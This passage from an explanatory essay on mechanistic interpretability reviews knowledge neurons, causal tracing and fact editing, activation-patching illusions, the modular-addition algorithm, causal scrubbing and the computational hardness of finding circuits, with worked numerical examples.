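They also tried classifying prompts with single numbers from a head's output, which they call neurons. In one model, a single neuron did as well as the whole head. In another, the neuron with the largest ablation effect separated the two kinds of prompt only 66.5% of the time, compared with 100% for the whole head. On the independent data, single-neuron classifiers did worse than chance in three of the five models.

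The heads' role is less certain than the classifier's accuracy suggests. To count as selective, a head had to matter more for retrieving the address than for answering three control questions, about the website's category, the meaning of "IP" and a sum. None of the controls required copying another detail from the prompt, such as a telephone number. The heads could therefore be general copying heads, which other researchers have found in language models. The name "network information heads" would then be wrong in the same way as "Donkey Kong transistor".

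### Neurons that store facts

The best-known attempt to attach such a name to neurons concerns factual knowledge. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2021) studied fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored MLP neurons by integrated gradients, moving each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value, and kept the neurons that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. The neurons also tended to activate on prompts that expressed the fact. In two preliminary case studies, the researchers used the neurons to update or erase facts.

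This is careful evidence that the neurons affect the answer, but weaker evidence that they store the fact. A neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" whenever a sentence about Ireland needs a city would pass the same tests. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences and had barely explored interactions between the neurons. They also acknowledge that it was unclear whether a model could use the stored knowledge for reasoning.

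Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, disputed the thesis that MLP weights work like a memory from which a model looks up facts. They found that the same methods could locate and edit grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun, which are not facts about the world. Edits to facts also often failed to carry over when a statement was reversed or a word was replaced with a synonym. For example, a model edited to say that the capital of France is Lyon might fail to complete "Lyon is the capital of" with "France". They concluded that the thesis is an oversimplification at best, and that an account of factual recall has to include attention and the relations between layers.

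Kadir and colleagues review later work that adds two complications. Several neurons can carry the same fact, like the two units of the OR network. Also, when answering a question takes several steps, the model often recalls facts by a shortcut that bypasses the knowledge neurons.

### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is where it appears to be located. It used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's tokens and restores selected activations. For each fact, it compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer's MLP weights replaced the fact with a new one.

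Tracing results were not useful for choosing which layer to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing found little. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one variant, the edit had to make the model produce the right answer even when noise hid the subject, which closely resembles what tracing measures. Edit success was then related to the tracing result, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

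Earlier studies often validated a location by editing the model there and checking that its answer changed. This check doesn't show whether edits work better where localisation is stronger, whether the chosen location is necessary, or whether editing another location would work better.

An edit can succeed in a place that ablation correctly identifies as unimportant. Suppose the output is $y = h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1 = 3$ carries the fact and $h_2 = 0$ contributes nothing. Ablation correctly gives all the importance to $h_1$. To change the output to −3, an editor can set $h_1$ to −3, or keep $h_1$ at 3 and set $h_2$ to −6. The second edit works even though the fact was not stored in $h_2$. A transformer has many such places because every later layer can add to the residual stream. The findings of Hase and colleagues are therefore compatible with accurate tracing, but they show that a successful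 edit is not evidence that the tracing was accurate.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

The second edit in that sum works by making an inactive unit active. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that activation patching can do the same without the researcher noticing. Their argument concerns patching along a direction, where the researcher replaces only one component of a layer's activations with its value from a second input. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

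$$h^{*} = h(x) + \big[(h(x') - h(x))\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Researchers often find $v$ by searching for the direction that makes the output behave as if some feature of the input had changed.

On input $x$, a layer of three neurons has activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the network's output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The network outputs its input through the third neuron. The first neuron also follows the input but doesn't affect the output. Changing the second neuron would change the output, but its pathway is dormant because the neuron is zero on every input.

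Now let $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, and patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for $x'$, even though the patch did not change the third neuron, which normally carries the information. The difference between the inputs came from the first neuron and reached the output through the second.

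Patching each of these neurons separately exposes the problem, because neither patch makes a difference. Nothing depends on the first neuron, and the second is zero on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues report that the problem also occurs in real language models, on the sentences about two names and on factual recall. It offers one explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding, since an edit can change an answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method altogether, and describe a case on the name task in which earlier circuit analysis had shown where to look and the direction held up.

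In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions seen in practice come from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The two groups disagree about how common the problem is and what should count as an illusion. Whoever is right, the three-neuron example shows that the expected change in output does not establish which route produced it. Checking the patched activations against their normal range would help, because the second neuron's value of 2 never occurs on a real input.

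### An algorithm for modular addition

In one well-known case, ablation did support a full explanation. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on about 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually learned to answer the others correctly.

The researchers began by examining the weights and activations. The model's representation of each number was made up almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at a few frequencies, which suggested that it places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

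1. The embedding turns each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few values of $k$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine the waves for $a$ and $b$ into waves for their sum, using identities such as $\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a logit that grows with $\sum_k \cos(w_k(a + b - c))$.

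The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a + b$ or differs from it by a multiple of 113. A smaller version, modulo 5, can be worked out by hand. For 4 + 3, the right answer is 2, and two frequencies give these scores:

| Candidate answer | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
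| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but adding a second widens its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015, because some wrong answer is always very close to the right one on the circle. The trained model used five frequencies, and a wrong answer that is close at one frequency is usually far away at another.

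The researchers then used ablation to test this account. If it was right, removing the components at the five frequencies should ruin the model's performance, and removing everything else should do little harm. Both predictions held. The researchers used their hypothesis to choose which directions to ablate, rather than searching through the neurons one by one. Ranking the neurons might have identified the most useful ones, but it would not have revealed the trigonometric identity that connects them.

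The conditions were unusually favourable because the network was tiny, the task had an exact mathematical definition, and periodic waves are natural to look for in arithmetic with remainders. The explanation is also specific to the network studied. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks with a somewhat different design, trained on the same task, can use a different procedure.

### Searching and testing

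Biology has a close parallel in the barn owl, which, as Krakauer and colleagues describe, locates a sound in the dark from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this in which signals from each ear travel along paths with different delays, and cells that detect simultaneous arrivals mark the direction. Experiments later found both the delay paths and the detector cells in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings and anatomy alone would have led to such a complete account. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm.

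Jeffress's proposal could have been wrong, whereas a search through units always has a result. If a researcher ablates 3,500 transistors or 250,000 neurons and sorts them by effect, some unit will come first. It is easy to think of a reason for this, but a large effect is compatible with many reasons. The carry hypothesis for the adder and the frequency hypothesis for modular addition each predict which interventions should do nothing, and the carry hypothesis even predicts the specific wrong answer. Searching is still a sensible way to find a hypothesis, but it becomes a problem when the researcher presents the same ablations as the test.

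Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 as a general way to carry out such tests. The researcher:

1. states what information each unit in the explanation carries, and which units the explanation treats as irrelevant;
2. replaces each relevant unit's activation with its value on another input that has the same information, according to the hypothesis;
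3. replaces each irrelevant unit's activation with its value on any random input;
4. makes all these replacements together, tracing back through the network, and measures how much of the original performance survives.

Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron carries only whether a sentence's subject is plural. To test this, the researcher can replace the neuron's activation on "The parents" with its activation on "The cars", and the model should still choose "are". If the neuron also carries whether the subject is a person, and the model uses that information, performance will suffer. This method is called causal scrubbing. Researchers swap in activations from inputs that should be equivalent and expect no change, as Yavuz did by exchanging activations between different questions about capitals. In ordinary activation patching, they instead use an input that differs in the feature of interest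 and look for a change.

A hypothesis can score well and still be uninformative or wrong. The hypothesis that every unit carries every detail of the input allows activations to be replaced only with those from identical inputs. The replacements change nothing, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. A hypothesis can also score well because errors in its different parts cancel out. Finally, the test cannot separate features that always occur together in its inputs. If all the plural subjects were people and all the singular ones were objects, the result would be the same whether the neuron responded to plural subjects or to people.

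### The difficulty of finding the best circuit

Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour is a more modest goal than explaining the behaviour, but it can still be intractable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) showed this for networks made of ordinary neuron layers, counting a circuit as sufficient if the output stays the same when everything outside it is ablated. They showed that finding the smallest set of units whose ablation changes the output is also intractable. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, any method that solves every case of these problems has a running time that grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

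The task is even harder if the circuit must work on every possible input instead of one. Many of the problems remain intractable even when researchers limit features such as the network's depth or the circuit's size, or accept an approximate answer. The Transmitter's *Trading places* treats such results as an insurmountable barrier to reducing networks to circuits.

These results describe the worst case. A typical proof constructs networks that encode a difficult logical puzzle, so that finding the smallest circuit would also solve the puzzle. Training may not produce such networks. Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is the standard example of an intractable problem, yet programs routinely solve very large formulas from engineering because those formulas have structure that the worst cases lack.

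Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is easy when every unit adds a separate amount to the output. A researcher can rank the units by contribution and keep the largest until they are enough. The effects of the neurons that Yavuz zeroed on the capital questions were close to additive. Backup heads and other joint effects make the search harder, because a unit's value then depends on which others are present. The theorems do not establish where large language models lie between these extremes.

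Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest problems that a program can solve quickly. One is to find a sufficient circuit containing at least one unit without which it fails. The whole network is sufficient and the empty one normally is not, so a program can put the units in any order, test the first half, and keep halving the interval in which the circuit goes from failing to working. With 1,000 units this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit fails if its last unit is removed, though it may be far from the smallest sufficient circuit.

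Even if we could solve the hard problems instantly, we would still only have a list of units. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their model adds without needing the smallest possible circuit.

### How a unit got its role

Neither ablation nor a gradient score on a finished network explains how training gave a unit its role. In the network with one hidden neuron, $h = \text{ReLU}(w_1x)$ and $y = w_2h$. If the correct output for $x = 1$ is 5, the weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 2.5$ give the right answer, and so do $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 5$. In both cases, the loss and its gradient with respect to each weight are zero, and the neuron's gradient times activation is 5. The score describes how the output would respond to a small change in the activation now, and none of these numbers show where the weights started or which examples changed them.

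A network's history has to be studied through copies saved during training. Nanda and colleagues repeated their ablations on such copies. Their model first memorised its training pairs, and much later its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly. Removing the key frequencies began to harm performance on the training pairs well before that rise, so the algorithm had been forming gradually while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, when the model lost most of what it had memorised. This use of ablation required an existing hypothesis about which frequencies to remove.

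Kadir and colleagues summarise work by other researchers, who followed attention heads through the training of language models and found that the heads take on and lose particular roles far more than MLP layers do. Some have tried to identify the training examples that caused an interpretable unit to form. Researchers can also change the training itself, as Leavitt and Morcos did with class selectivity.

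### Where researchers now stand

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a review of the field by nearly thirty researchers, including Nanda and Geiger, who were on opposite sides of the argument about dormant pathways. It describes gradient methods as first-order estimates of an intervention's effect and warns that ablation can push a model into states it never normally reaches. It also criticises studies that present a hypothesis about a unit as a conclusion. In circuit discovery, researchers usually choose the task themselves, and that task need not match any division within the model. To solve these problems, the review calls for better ways of dividing networks into parts and stricter validation of what each part is claimed to do.

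*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) argues that interpretability has no accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful, so it is difficult to tell an accurate account of a model's computation from a story that people have imposed on it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) finds that a single behaviour can have several valid circuits. It mentions the pragmatic option of requiring only that an explanation let people predict or control the model. A circuit that predicts the effects of interventions could then be useful even if another circuit predicts them equally well.

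*Trading places* is more pessimistic, arguing that neuroscientists keep using their tools largely because they have nothing better, even though researchers have known for nearly a decade that these tools can fail on fairly simple circuitry. It also cites misleading localisation and edits that succeeded outside the supposed location. Cammarata's October 2026 essay takes nearly the opposite view, since a network in which most neurons have one main job would already be divided into parts that people can study. Even if he is right about the parts, researchers would still have to work out what they compute together, as engineers can for a processor in which each transistor does one simple thing.
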